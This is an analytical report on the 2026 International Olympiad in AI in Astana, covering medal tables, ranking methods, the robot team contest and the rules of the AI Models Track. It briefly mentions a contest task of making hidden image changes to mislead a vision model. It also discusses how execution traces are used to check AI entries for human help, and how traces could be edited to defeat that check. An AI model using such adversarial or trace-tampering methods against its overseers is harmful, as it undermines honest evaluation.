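Ministries and newspapers compile the unofficial country table by adding up students' medals, usually ranking countries by golds, then silvers, then bronzes.

On that basis Russia came first, with seven golds and a bronze, which went to Alexey Kolegov from Izhevsk. China came second with three silvers and five golds, its first golds at this olympiad. Poland was third, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish students excel at the international AI Olympics* (2026), and Romania was fourth, according to Dumitrescu's *Romania comes in fourth at International Olympiad in AI with 8 medals* (2026). The hosts were sixth, according to DKNews.kz's *Kazakhstan Wins Eight Medals at IOAI 2026, Ranks 6th Overall* (2026).

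The country in fifth place is harder to identify. If countries are ranked by golds, it won either three golds and weaker other medals than Romania's, or two golds and at least three silvers. Georgia, which won two golds, is one candidate.

The table gives 3 points for a gold, 2 for a silver and 1 for a bronze. The last column counts only each team's four best medals.

| Country or territory | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Total | Points | Points, best four |
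|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 7 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 22 | 12 |
| China | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 21 | 12 |
| Poland | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| Romania | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 16 | 11 |
| Kazakhstan | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| Vietnam | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 9 |
| Singapore | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 9 |
| Indonesia | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Iran | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
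| Taiwan | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Türkiye | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Philippines | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Moldova | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The figures for the countries below Kazakhstan come from separate national announcements and news reports, including those by Nguyen and Nguyen for Vietnam, Singapore's Ministry of Education (2026), Focus Taiwan (2026) and TÜBİTAK. Indonesia and Iran won identical sets of medals, according to RRI's *Indonesia Wins Four Medals at 2026 IOAI Competition* (2026) and Press TV's *Pezeshkian congratulates Iran’s AI Olympiad team on four-medal haul at IOAI 2026* (2026). Kyrgyzstan won a gold and a silver, according to Кабар's *Кыргызстандык окуучулар ЖИ боюнча эл аралык олимпиадада 2 медаль жеңди* (2026).

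The table is far from complete. The 14 teams listed won 27 of the 37 golds but only 81 of the 220 medals. India, which came third in Beijing, is not listed but may well belong near the top.

### How the order depends on the method

Russia won seven golds, China five and Poland four, but the three countries' scores were only one point apart. Russia, China, Poland, Romania and Kazakhstan each won eight medals, the most a country can win.

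The 3–2–1 scale is arbitrary, but Russia would also lead on many others. If a gold is worth g points, a silver s and a bronze b, Russia has 7g + b and China has 5g + 3s. Russia is therefore ahead when

2(g − s) > s − b.

The gap in points between gold and silver has to be more than half the gap between silver and bronze. On the 3–2–1 scale the two gaps are equal. On a 5–4–1 scale, which makes a silver worth almost as much as a gold, China would win by 37 points to 36.

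The students' places in the ranking suggest how large the steps between medals should be. In Astana, gold covered roughly places 1 to 37, silver 38 to 110 and bronze 111 to 220. If each medallist finished in the middle of their band, Russia still leads narrowly, with an average place of about 37, against 40 for China and 46 or 47 for Poland. Kolegov's bronze could be anywhere from 111th to 220th place, and that alone could move the Russian average by almost 14 places. Adding up the students' scores would compare the teams better, if the IOAI published them.

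If one of the seven Russian gold medallists had won silver instead, Russia and China would have tied on 21 points.

The ranking method matters more further down the table. Kyrgyzstan ranks above Taiwan by golds, although Taiwan won seven medals and Kyrgyzstan won two. By points, Taiwan leads 10 to 5.

The 2025 results have the same problem. A table on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, puts Singapore sixth in Beijing because Singapore won only two golds. But Singapore also won five silvers, and by points it would share second place with Poland. Kazakhstan won three golds. Astana Hub, which counted only golds, placed it joint second, while Codeforces, which used silvers and bronzes to break ties, placed it fourth. Both placings are defensible, so anyone announcing a country's place should also state the method.

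### Four students or eight

A country that sends one team of four can win at most 12 points, while a country with two teams can win 24. The Codeforces table shows how much this matters, because it gives the number of contestants for each country in Beijing:

| Contestants in Beijing | Students | Golds | Medals | Share of students with a medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the 20 countries and territories with eight students | 160 | 24 | 99 | 62% |
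| All others | 124 | 0 | 43 | 35% |

Every gold went to a country that sent eight students. Countries with a strong national olympiad have more good students to send, and often more money to send them, so this result does not show that a second team makes the first one better. But a second team does give a country four more chances at gold. A country that has to choose only four students in June may leave out the one who would have done best in August.

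Counting only each country's four best medals removes part of the advantage of large teams. On this measure Russia, China and Poland tie for first with four golds each. The comparison still slightly favours large teams, because their best four are picked after the contest, while small teams have to pick their members before it.

The countries can also be compared by points per student. Romania, which placed fourth, averaged 2.0, and Kazakhstan, the host, averaged 1.75. Indonesia and Iran each sent four students to Beijing. If they also sent four to Astana, they averaged 2.0 as well.

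Averages have the opposite flaw, because bringing more students can lower a country's score. Japan entered two teams in Beijing, which appear separately in the Codeforces table. One won a gold, a silver and two bronzes, an average of 1.75 points. The other won a single bronze. Counting both teams lowers Japan's average to 1.0, even though the second team didn't affect the first team's results and let four more teenagers spend a week at the olympiad.

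No single measure is completely fair, but the best-four measure is probably the fairest for comparing richer and poorer countries, especially since the IOAI's financial aid pays for only one team.

### Compared with Beijing

The 2025 individual contest in Beijing had 284 contestants, who won 24 golds, 47 silvers and 71 bronzes, exactly the numbers the medal rule gives for 284 students. The total usually given for Beijing is 310, which is 26 higher. Astana's total of 466 is also 26 higher than the probable 440 in its individual contest. If the extra 26 were the GAITE students in both years, that simpler contest did not grow, while the individual contest grew by 55%.

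| Country | Beijing, gold–silver–bronze | Astana, gold–silver–bronze | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 6–1–1 | 7–0–1 | 21 → 22 |
| China | 0–4–3 | 5–3–0 | 11 → 21 |
| Poland | 3–3–1 | 4–4–0 | 16 → 20 |
| Romania | 1–4–3 | 3–2–3 | 14 → 16 |
| Kazakhstan | 3–1–3 | 2–2–4 | 14 → 14 |
| Vietnam | 3–1–3 | 2–1–4 | 14 → 12 |
| Singapore | 2–5–0 | 1–3–3 | 16 → 12 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 0–0–1 | 1–1–0 | 1 → 5 |

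China improved most, from no golds at home in 2025 to five in Astana. Russia did slightly better than in 2025, but its lead over the next country shrank from five points to one. Russia has almost no room to improve, since a perfect result would be eight golds and 24 points.

Kazakhstan won one more medal than in 2025 but one fewer gold, even though the organisers had 13 more golds to award. Its points did not change. Competing at home does not seem to have helped Kazakhstan much, or China in 2025, which also finished behind ten other countries by golds.

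Because the field was larger, students won 78 more medals than in Beijing. The first seven countries in the table won only three of these additional medals, mainly because each country can enter at most eight students and these seven had already won 51 of a possible 56 medals in Beijing.

Some went to countries that had never taken part. The Philippines won a silver and three bronzes with four students. The silver medallist, Theo Lorenzo Bustamante, came 80th. Moldova sent only three students to its first official IOAI, and all three won medals, according to Radio Moldova's *Moldovan students win three medals at the International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad* (2026). (Its figure of 131 participating countries matches the IOAI's list of accredited countries, many of which did not come.)

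AlphaGalileo states that 11 of 18 debuting countries won at least one silver. More than 18 countries must have debuted, because the number of countries rose by 45 and most of the 32 from Burgas had presumably returned by 2025. The 18 may be the debuting countries that won any medal. Even so, silvers for 11 new countries would be a strong start, which suggests that many of them already had good students from mathematics and informatics.

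### Did Russia win three times?

The AI Alliance says that Russia has won the championship every year. PrimaMedia.ru's *Сборная России в третий раз стала абсолютным чемпионом на Международной олимпиаде по ИИ* (2026) gives the same ranking and credits it to Sberbank's press service. A senior Sberbank executive chairs the Alliance's supervisory board, so the Russian reports probably share one source.

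In 2026 this hardly matters, because the leading teams' medals are public. Polish and Romanian media, which had no reason to favor Russia, also placed their own teams third and fourth.

**In 2025** Russia won the most golds and points in the individual contest, though Romania matched its total of eight medals. HSE University's *HSE Students Win International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* lists the same medals for Russia as Codeforces does. In the team contest, a Polish team won first prize, according to Poznan.pl, the website of the city of Poznań, and Russia won a silver.

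The claim is much weaker for 2024. Medals in Burgas went to teams, so nobody could compile a country table like those Russia led in 2025 and 2026. The only sign of Russia among the participants is a team from Letovo, a Moscow school. The Alliance's announcement doesn't name the team that won in 2024 or specify the round.

Russia has topped a country table twice. The third title belongs at most to the team of one school, Letovo, in a different kind of contest. It is still reasonable to call a Letovo victory a success for Russian students, and Alexander Povarov, one of the Russians who won gold in Astana, goes to school there.

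The name "Russia" matters because the country's status at science olympiads has been a political question since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The International Mathematical Olympiad responded by letting Russian students compete only as individuals, without their country's name or flag. The IOAI seems to have taken a different course by its second year, since the 2025 table lists "Russia". The table also has a separate, unexplained entry for an "IOAI Team" of four students, which may have been a neutral label. The country competed as Russia again in Astana.

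The lists of teams do not show which flag the students carried at the ceremonies, or whether any delegation objected. Ukraine took part, so it did not boycott the event over Russia's presence.

### How officials and sponsors read the medals

Russian officials and business leaders treated the result as evidence about the whole country. Alexander Vedyakhin, the Sberbank executive who chairs the Alliance's supervisory board, said the three victories indicated how developed Russian AI is. Stanislav Bliznyuk, the head of T-Bank, spoke of "technological sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology. The Alliance's chief executive, Valeria Vorobyova, hoped for a predictable supply of specialists for businesses. Dmitry Chernyshenko, a deputy prime minister, mentioned two national projects and Russia's ties with Kazakhstan.

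Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister responsible for AI, linked Beketov's second place to the government's investment in computing, training and Alem.ai. The connection is doubtful, because Alem.ai opened only ten months before the olympiad and Kazakhstan had won more golds before then. Danabek Kaliazhdarov of the programming federation said the medals proved that the country was already producing world-class young specialists. The federation had prepared the team, so he was also praising his own organization's work. Mikhail Lomtadze, the head of the sponsor Kaspi, said in Время that people who create technology should first ask how it will change the lives of others.

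Vietnam's education ministry chose its eight students through a test that 1,188 took and a second round for 246 of them. Their results therefore show very little about the teaching that millions of other students receive, though the ministry said the medals confirmed the quality of the country's general education, according to Vietnam News Agency's *Vietnam wins seven medals at 3rd International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

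The Next Web's *Romania beat far richer nations at the AI Olympiad* (2026) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar result. It described Romania's foundations in AI as among the weakest in the EU and credited the medals to the students' talent, with little help from the state. The headline's "on talent alone" goes too far, because the school olympiads from which Romania picks its team find and train talented children for years. If eight medals can be a sign of good AI policy in one country and of success despite bad policy in another, they cannot show whether a country's policy is good.

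### What medals show about a country

Luck can't explain why the top countries win so many medals, though it can decide the order among them. About half of the contestants win a medal, so if all students were equally good, a team of eight would win seven or more medals about 3.5% of the time. The chance of doing so two years running would be roughly 1 in 800. Seven countries did it: Russia, China, Poland, Romania, Kazakhstan, Vietnam and Singapore.

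They can all find eight strong students and get them ready. This ability could come from good schools, a good selection contest, intensive coaching or a tradition of olympiads in related subjects, but the table doesn't show how much each contributes. Some medallists owe little to any system. Krzysztof Rojek, who won gold for Poland in 2025, had spent only three years on AI and had mostly taught himself, according to Poznan.pl.

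The limit of eight also hides how many other good students a country has. China has more than 70 times as many people as Romania, but each can win at most eight medals. A country with eight excellent students could tie with one that has eight thousand, although the difference matters a lot to an economy that needs AI researchers.

A country's place in the table is a poor guide to its AI industry, and the United States is the clearest example. It is home to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but it finished twelfth in Beijing, with no golds. Companies like these can hire adults from all over the world, including former contestants from countries that beat the American team.

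### What medals show about a student

A gold medal is good evidence that a student can quickly build working models in several areas, because the tasks covered different subjects. According to the AI Alliance, the first round in Astana involved audio, robots in a virtual environment and a search for words by meaning. In the second round, students had to make hidden changes to images to mislead a vision model, detect text written by language models, and generate versions of the olympiad's logo.

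Research also requires abilities that six problems with a known metric and a two-day limit do not test, such as choosing a worthwhile question and working on it for months with other people. A single result is also noisy, as the changes in the Kazakh team from one year to the next suggest, so two good results a year apart would be much stronger evidence than one.

There is no evidence yet on what IOAI medallists do later, because the first competed in 2024 and most are still students. The best available comparison is with mathematics. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed people who competed at the mathematical olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each additional point, out of 42, was associated with 2.6% more publications in mathematics and 4.5% more citations. At that rate, ten more points would correspond to nearly 30% more publications. Gold medallists were about fifty times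 as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten best mathematics departments.

These results support taking olympiad scores seriously, but there are several reasons for caution in applying them to the IOAI:

- The study measures success in academic mathematics. Many AI specialists work for companies, where their best work may never appear in a paper.
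- Everyone in the study had already reached the olympiad. It does not show how medallists compare with equally able teenagers who never entered.
- A high score may reflect talent, but it can also open doors to universities and scholarships. The study cannot fully separate the two.
- AI is changing much faster than mathematics did in the 1980s and 1990s. Skills that win a medal in 2026, such as writing a training loop quickly, may be worth less by the time the medallists start work.

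The study also found that contestants from low-income countries later published about a third less than contestants from rich countries with the same score. Since their talent was equal at 18, the difference probably came from what happened afterwards, including access to good universities and the need to earn a living. If the same is true in AI, paying for a student's flight to the olympiad solves only the first part of the problem, and a later scholarship could do more.

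## The team contest with robots

Students compete individually for medals but work together in the Team Challenge. In 2026 they programmed robots made by Galbot, a Chinese company that DKNews.kz lists among the olympiad's global partners. Every team wrote a program for a simulated robot, and the ten best teams then tried to make their programs work on a real robot.

Some of the rules probably carried over from 2025. Under that year's IOAI rules, GAITE teams took part alongside everyone else, so newcomers had the same task as the strongest countries. Team members sat together and could talk to one another, but not to anyone outside the hall. The task was given only in English, but students could use a translation website.

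### From the simulator to Alem.ai

The table combines the IOAI's June slides with its published schedule.

| Date in 2026 | Stage | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| From 10 July | Preparation at home | All |
| 3 August, 14:00–19:00 | Simulation round | All |
| 4–6 August | Practice on the robots | Best ten |
| 7 August, 9:00–12:00 | Final on the robots | Best ten |

The simulation round came at the end of the day, after the opening ceremony and the practice session for the individual contest. Teams had an hour that evening to submit appeals. The organisers planned to announce the ten finalists between 17:00 and 19:00 the next day, after the students had finished their first individual round.

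Pokidaev reported that the finalists then moved to the Alem.ai centre to adapt and debug their programs. The dates given for this work were 4–6 August, but the same students sat the second individual round on 6 August, which left them 5 August and two evenings at most. Students who worked on the robot before that round, which counted towards medals, had less time to rest.

The final lasted three hours. If the ten teams had taken turns on a single robot, each would have had 18 minutes, including setup. More robots would have given each team more time, but probably not enough for dozens of attempts.

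### What the robot had to do

News reports describe the contest's format but not the exact task. The best guide to the task is *ioailab*, the official simulation platform for the 2026 Team Challenge. It runs on Isaac Lab, Nvidia's software for training simulated robots, and models the Galbot G1, a robot with two arms on a wheeled base.

The platform includes tasks called PickCube, PickToShelf and SortToShelf. Their names suggest that the robot had to pick up a cube, put objects on a shelf, and sort several objects onto the right shelves. The platform treats the two shelf tasks as components and also has a compound task, which presumably joins components like these into one continuous run. The final may have used other objects or a different layout.

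A Galbot robot had done similar work in August 2025, when it won a contest in picking medicines from six sets of shelves, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Galbot Clinches Gold Medal at World Humanoid Robot Games* (2025). It worked without remote control, unlike most of the 22 teams' robots, and finished 160 points ahead of the runner-up. The article reads like a press release, but the result suggests that the hardware can pick items from shelves, so the students' main difficulty was probably the software.

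The simulated robot has cameras and other sensors. At every step, a program must return a complete set of control values for it. *ioailab* supports two ways of writing such a program.

The traditional approach divides the job into parts. A program called YOLO finds the object in a camera image and draws a box around it. A second, FoundationPose, estimates where the object is in space and which way it is turned. A motion planner then calculates a collision-free path for the arm. The team writes the code that connects these parts and puts the movements in order: open the gripper, move above the cube, go down, close, lift.

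The other way is to have a model learn the movements from examples, in four stages:

1. **Collect.** The motion planner carries out the task in the simulator, or a person steers the robot by remote control, while the software records everything.
2. **Expand.** A tool called Mimic turns a few recordings into many by adapting the movements to new positions of the objects.
3. **Train.** A diffusion model learns from the recordings and then generates movements, much as other diffusion models generate images.
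4. **Evaluate.** The trained model controls the robot in new simulated attempts, and the team counts how many succeed.

Planning is easy in the first stage because a simulator can give the planner the exact position of every object, but the trained model has to rely on the robot's sensor data.

Both methods become less reliable as the task gets longer. If handling one object takes six steps (find, reach, grip, lift, carry and place) and each works 95% of the time, the robot will handle one object successfully in 74% of attempts, but five in a row in only 21%. A team therefore gains a lot by making its weakest step a little more reliable.

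It is unclear how the judges awarded points in 2026. The 2025 rules left the scoring to each year's task statement. In simulation, a computer can check whether an object has reached the right shelf and could give partial credit for each step. In the final, the teams' explanations may also have counted, because Astana Hub wrote beforehand that teams would present their solutions to an international jury.

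### How a grasp that works in simulation can miss

Suppose the robot has to pick up a cube 5 cm wide with a gripper that opens to 8 cm. If the gripper comes down centered on the cube, there is 1.5 cm to spare on each side. In the simulator, the program does this perfectly a hundred times in a row.

The real robot runs the same code correctly, but its camera sits one degree off the angle in the program's settings. At a distance of one metre, this shifts the estimated position of the cube by about 1.7 cm. The clearance is only 1.5 cm, so one finger lands on top of the cube instead of beside it.

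Even with a perfectly mounted camera, other differences could spoil the grasp:

- **Friction.** If the cube weighs 200 grams and each finger presses with 2.5 newtons, the grip holds at a friction coefficient of 0.6. At 0.3, which is quite possible with smooth plastic, the cube slips out.
- **Sensor noise.** Real depth cameras give slightly different distances each time, and shiny surfaces can confuse them badly.
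- **Delay.** A hand moving at 20 cm a second travels 2 cm in a tenth of a second. If the program steers by images that are a tenth of a second old, it will correct the movement too late.
- **Lighting.** A program that recognises a red cube by its colour may lose it under a yellowish lamp or in a shadow.

Robotics researchers call the resulting drop in performance the sim-to-real gap, and companies struggle with it too. Another robot contest in 2026 grew out of the same concern, according to eWeek's *AGIBOT World Challenge 2026 Tests Humanoid Robots in Real-World Settings* (2026), and required its finalists to complete tasks on a physical humanoid in Vienna.

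The tilted camera is fairly easy to fix once the team knows about it. The students can put a marker at a known position, compare that position with the one the program calculates, and correct for the difference. Averaging 16 images would cut random noise to about a quarter, but it would not reduce the error from the tilt, which is the same in every image.

A more general remedy, if the robot also has a camera on its wrist, is to take a second picture from 20 cm away, where an error of one degree shifts the cube's estimated position by only about 3.5 mm. The program can also check the gap between the fingers after they close. If it is less than 5 cm, the cube is not between them and the robot should try again. With a 70% chance of success per attempt, three attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success, but only if the misses are random and not caused by something like a tilted camera,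 which would make the robot miss in the same way each time.

For learned models, the usual remedy is domain randomisation. The team trains the model in thousands of simulated rooms with different friction, lighting, camera angles and delays, so that the real room is one more variation. This takes a lot of computing time and can make the robot overcautious. Finalists with a day and two evenings probably gained more from calibrating the camera and making the robot grip harder and move more slowly.

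### The awards in Astana

Pinehurst School's *World Champions at the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that New Zealand's team of four, which included two of the school's students, came first among 128 teams from 108 countries. The number of teams is plausible, since DKNews.kz had reported more than 120 before the event. The school is not a neutral source, but an official announcement supports its account.

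That announcement, from Kazakhstan's ministry for AI, names the winners of three special awards, according to Kazpravda.kz:

| Award | Team | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Best Demonstration | New Zealand | Best performance in the robot contest |
| Creative Robot Design | Hong Kong | Most creative robot design |
| AI-Native Robotics | Brazil | Best use of "AI-native" methods in robotics |

These awards appear to be separate from first, second and third place. Under the 2025 rules, the three highest-scoring teams receive trophies, and Pinehurst School lists New Zealand's first place and its Best Demonstration award separately. Hong Kong and Brazil may have finished second and third, but the announcement does not confirm this.

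The design award is puzzling, because the finalists programmed robots that Galbot had already built. It may have been for how the team made the robot behave, or for something the students added to it. "AI-native" presumably means Brazil relied more on a trained model than on hand-written steps.

The reports do not list the other finalists or describe the runs, so they do not show how much worse the programs performed on the robots than in the simulator. Each finalist's success rates in both would be the most useful figures. If the best team in simulation came ninth on the real machines, that would suggest that it had fitted its program too closely to the simulator. The IOAI could publish these figures without revealing anything that future contestants should not know.

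### From music videos to factories

Under the 2025 rules, the style of the Team Challenge changes every year. In Burgas in 2024, when the contest was still called the "Practical Round", teams used existing AI tools to design an album cover and a music video for a Bulgarian pop star's next song. This required taste and skill with image and video generators more than programming. It must also have been hard to judge, since there is no automatic test for a good album cover as there is for whether a cube is on a shelf.

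The next year's challenge in Beijing, "Future Factory", had a simulated stage and a final on Galbot robots, as the 2026 contest did. IOAI credits the task to a team from Galbot and Beijing National Day School, the host. The style therefore changed completely after the first edition but much less after the second.

The simulator changed from Galbot's *SynthNova Physics Simulator* in 2025 to Isaac Lab in 2026. SynthNova used MuJoCo, a physics engine that runs on an ordinary processor. Isaac Lab produces more realistic images and can run many simulated robots at once, but it normally needs a powerful Nvidia graphics card. Unless the organisers lent teams computing power in July, students without such a card would have found it harder to prepare at home than the year before.

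### A contest that does not count towards medals

In the individual contest, the data stay the same every time a student runs a program, and the task specifies the metric. In the team contest, the robot moves the objects it is meant to pick up, so an early mistake changes everything that follows. The contest also tests whether four people can divide the work and combine their parts. If one student's vision program measures distances in centimetres and another's arm controller uses metres, the robot will fail even if each program is correct on its own.

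The results of the two contests can differ. None of the three special awards went to Russia, China or Poland, the leading countries in the medal table, and the only individual medal that Pinehurst School mentions for New Zealand's team is a bronze. But three awards are too few to show that the contests measure different abilities. Strong teams may also have cared less about a contest in which they could not win a medal.

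Excluding the robot contest from the medals is sensible because a short robot final is a noisy test. Suppose one team's program succeeds in 80% of attempts and another's in 60%. If each gets five attempts, the weaker program will win outright about 14% of the time and tie another 21%. In an individual round, by contrast, a model can answer thousands of test questions in a few minutes.

The contest also raises a question of fairness, because Galbot supplies the robots, supported the olympiad as a partner and helped write the 2025 task. If medals depended on the result, countries where students can practise on a Galbot robot would have a considerable advantage, and delegations could reasonably object to a sponsor helping to set the problem. Because the contest awards only trophies, the organisers can accept the company's help and try new kinds of task.

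The disadvantage is that teams have little reason to prepare. A country with a few weeks of training left will spend them on the individual tasks, because ministries, sponsors and universities look at medals. Finalists are even slightly worse off for doing well, since they have to work on the robot between the two medal rounds. The organisers could avoid this by holding both individual rounds first and then giving the finalists a free day with the robots, although this would probably make the olympiad a day longer.

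## The separate contest for AI systems

On 4 and 6 August, while the students worked in the hall, AI systems were due to attempt the same problems remotely in the AI Models Track. Four months later, the IOAI does not appear to have published a list of entrants or their results. It did publish detailed rules, which explain what a result would mean.

### What counts as an entry

A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs other software to run the code it writes and return the output. IOAI therefore defines an "AI system" as a combination of three parts:

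- the **model** itself, usually a large language model
- a **harness**, the software through which the model opens files, runs programs and submits solutions
- an **orchestration** method, which divides the work among several agents (for example, one copy of the model plans, three try different ideas and a fifth checks their code)

The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another, so a gold medal would belong to the combination of model and harness.

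Each organisation could enter up to three systems, at most one of which could use a model unavailable to the public. The first entry was free, or the first two for sponsors, and each additional entry cost €25,000. Organisations did not have to send anyone to Astana. Observers who attended paid €1,700 each, but the fee for an additional system covered two observers.

The definition of an organisation favours large companies. A company with fewer than 500 employees counts as one organisation, while in a larger one every business unit with its own vice-president counts separately. A company with ten such units could therefore enter ten systems for free, while a start-up would pay €50,000 to enter three. At universities, each laboratory under a permanent faculty member counts as an organisation.

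### A session from start to finish

At the start of the students' round, the IOAI releases the three problems to the entrants on Kaggle, the data-science competition website. Each system's operator enters a short starting prompt written by the IOAI and may then watch but not help.

The system reads the first problem, looks at the data and writes a simple solution. It submits the code through MCP, a standard way of connecting language models to other software. Kaggle runs the code on a machine with one GPU and returns a score. The system can then change its approach and try again, up to 50 times per problem, within the six hours.

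The rules set a target of under 30 minutes for each submission. It is unclear whether Kaggle ran an entry's submissions in parallel. If it ran them one after another, a session would have time for only 12 30-minute runs, or four per problem, and using all 150 submissions would mean an average of 2.4 minutes each. Either way, the system can first test its ideas on the laboratory's own computers and submit only the promising ones.

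If the system stops early because it wrongly concludes that it has finished, the operator may enter a second prompt from the IOAI that tells it to continue. The operator may also restart a service that has failed, but may not correct a bug or suggest an idea. A system that misunderstands a problem could therefore waste the entire session on it.

The system also has to write a short technical report on each problem within 30 minutes of the end. The IOAI intends to publish these reports, which could be useful to students. Xu Qiwen of China, who won the 2026 informatics olympiad, told Raxmatullayeva (*From code to reasoning*, 2026) that he trains partly by studying how AI systems approach problems.

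The organisations are expected to publish how long each system took, how much it cost in dollars and how many tokens it used. The IOAI planned to use these figures to help rank systems with equally good solutions, and to find out how much work a model can do for a given price.

### Why the scores are not student points

IOAI scales a student's score on each problem mainly against the best student's result. In the AI Models Track, it rescales results against the best AI entry and then ranks the entries by percentile. Student and AI scores are therefore on different scales, even though the problems are the same.

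In an invented example, the baseline has an accuracy of 60% on one problem, the best student reaches 90%, and four AI systems take part. The example assumes that both contests use the same baseline and that a percentile is the share of other AI entries that a system beats, since the rules do not specify either.

| AI entry | Accuracy | Score against the best AI entry | Percentile among AI entries | Points under the student formula |
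|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100 | 100 | 66.67 |
| B | 75% | 75 | 67 | 50.00 |
| C | 70% | 50 | 33 | 33.33 |
| D | 65% | 25 | 0 | 16.67 |

System A has a perfect score in its own contest, but a student with the same program would earn only 67 points.

The percentiles can also understate how well a system did. If the four systems had reached 95%, 94%, 93% and 92%, their percentiles would be the same. System D would still rank last, although it would have beaten every student.

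*LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on problems from 72 informatics contests and placed GPT-5 at about the 82nd percentile of the human contestants. An 82nd percentile in the AI Models Track would instead compare a system only with other AI systems. Its meaning would also depend on how many systems took part, since second place out of four and 14th out of 40 both come to a percentile of 67.

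The IOAI plans to publish the systems' percentiles but not their individual scores. It also reserves for itself any comparison with the students, which it says would be made "in bounded form", but it does not explain the phrase. The clearest comparison would be to run each system's final programs on the students' test data and score the results with the formula used for the students.

### Checking that nobody helped

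The systems run on the entrants' own computers, so no supervisor can see whether an engineer fixes a bug during the run. The IOAI relies instead on execution traces, which are records of the run that include the time and content of each model input and output, the tools used, the work of any additional agents, the results of running code and all system prompts written by people.

The jury could look in the traces for an instruction that did not come from the IOAI, or for a sudden correction that the preceding steps don't explain. But the organisation records the traces itself, so a determined cheat could edit them. The traces would probably help the jury catch careless rule-breaking more than deliberate fraud.

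The jury keeps the traces confidential because they may reveal how a company's system works. Confidentiality matters because each entrant may nominate a representative to the track's jury. These representatives can ask questions and propose decisions, but the scientific committee and the Board make the binding ones. Only the jury members assigned to verification see the traces, and the IOAI should ensure none of them works for a competitor. Google could have had three roles at once, since it is a global partner of the olympiad, owns Kaggle and was free to enter.

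Entrants cannot withdraw after taking part, but they have 48 hours after learning their percentiles to choose whether to be listed under their own name or a pseudonym. A pseudonymous entry stays on the leaderboard but cannot win a medal. This makes entering less risky for companies, and it is better than letting weak results disappear because readers can still see the whole range. However, the named entries will probably have better results than the average entry, since companies with poor results have more reason to use a pseudonym.

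Under the rules document, models that the public cannot use are also ineligible for awards, because the jury must be able to reproduce results independently. These models still receive a percentile for reference. The jury may be unable to reproduce even a public model's result, because doing so also requires the harness, which may be private.

### Where the rules and the web page differ

The IOAI described the track in a rules document and on a web page with questions and answers. They disagree on several points:

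| | Rules document | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| Registration deadline | 15 July | 27 July, after an expression of interest by 20 July |
| Operator's role | Start the run and restart failed services | Also enter the IOAI's continuation prompt |
| Models the public cannot use | Ranked, but no awards | Welcome to enter, with no mention of a bar on awards |
| Recognition | Certificates at gold, silver or bronze level | Official medals, and a talk at a symposium for the top systems |
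| Announcement of awards | About six weeks after the event | Within four weeks of an entrant submitting its traces |

The web page is probably more recent, because it gives the later deadline. IOAI had warned that it might update the rules before the event, but not substantially change the format. The different deadlines and the continuation prompt fit that description. The bar on awards is more important, because a company that read only the web page could have entered an unreleased model hoping for a gold medal.

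### No published result

Before the event, the IOAI wrote that several major AI laboratories, which it did not name, had expressed interest. This did not commit them to anything. On 5 August, between the two sessions, Pokidaev described the track and the companies that could enter it, but he did not name any entrants either.

The rules provided for a full set of results. Anyone could submit solutions from 10 August, in a stage planned to last three weeks. The committee, the jury and the Board then had up to a week each to prepare, review and approve the report. On that timetable, the IOAI should have announced the awards by about 21 September.

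In early December, IOAI's home page featured the 2027 olympiad and photographs from Astana, but no result from the AI Models Track. There seems to be no public list of entrants, verified ranking, awards, costs, technical reports or official comparison with the students. Verification may have taken longer than planned, or too few systems may have entered for a useful ranking, and it is not certain that any competed.

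The IOAI has made the 2026 problems public, as it promised, and researchers can test models on them without waiting for the official report. No independent test of current models on these problems seems to have been published yet, so the best evidence comes from other contests.

### What AI systems have done at other olympiads

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, AI systems went from a silver-medal score to full marks in two years. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems, according to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. People first had to translate the problems into formal mathematical language, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025, general-purpose models from Google and OpenAI each solved five problems, according to The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025). Neither used tools or the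 internet.

In July 2026, AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, achieved perfect scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). Huawei took part at the organisers' invitation and scored 42 out of 42, according to 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*. Its agent system was built for the contest and could use software for algebra and for drawing geometric figures.

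Progress in informatics was just as fast. In 2025, OpenAI's system scored higher than all but five of the 330 students at the International Olympiad in Informatics, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. The system had the same five hours and limit of 50 submissions as the students.

By November 2026, two models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had perfect scores in Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), an independent test on informatics olympiad problems. The best student at the 2026 informatics olympiad, Xu, scored 498.27 out of 600, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026).

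The same test shows why the IOAI asks for costs. GPT-6 Astra cost $6.50 per test, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.89% for $1.26, which would make Sol the better choice for many users.

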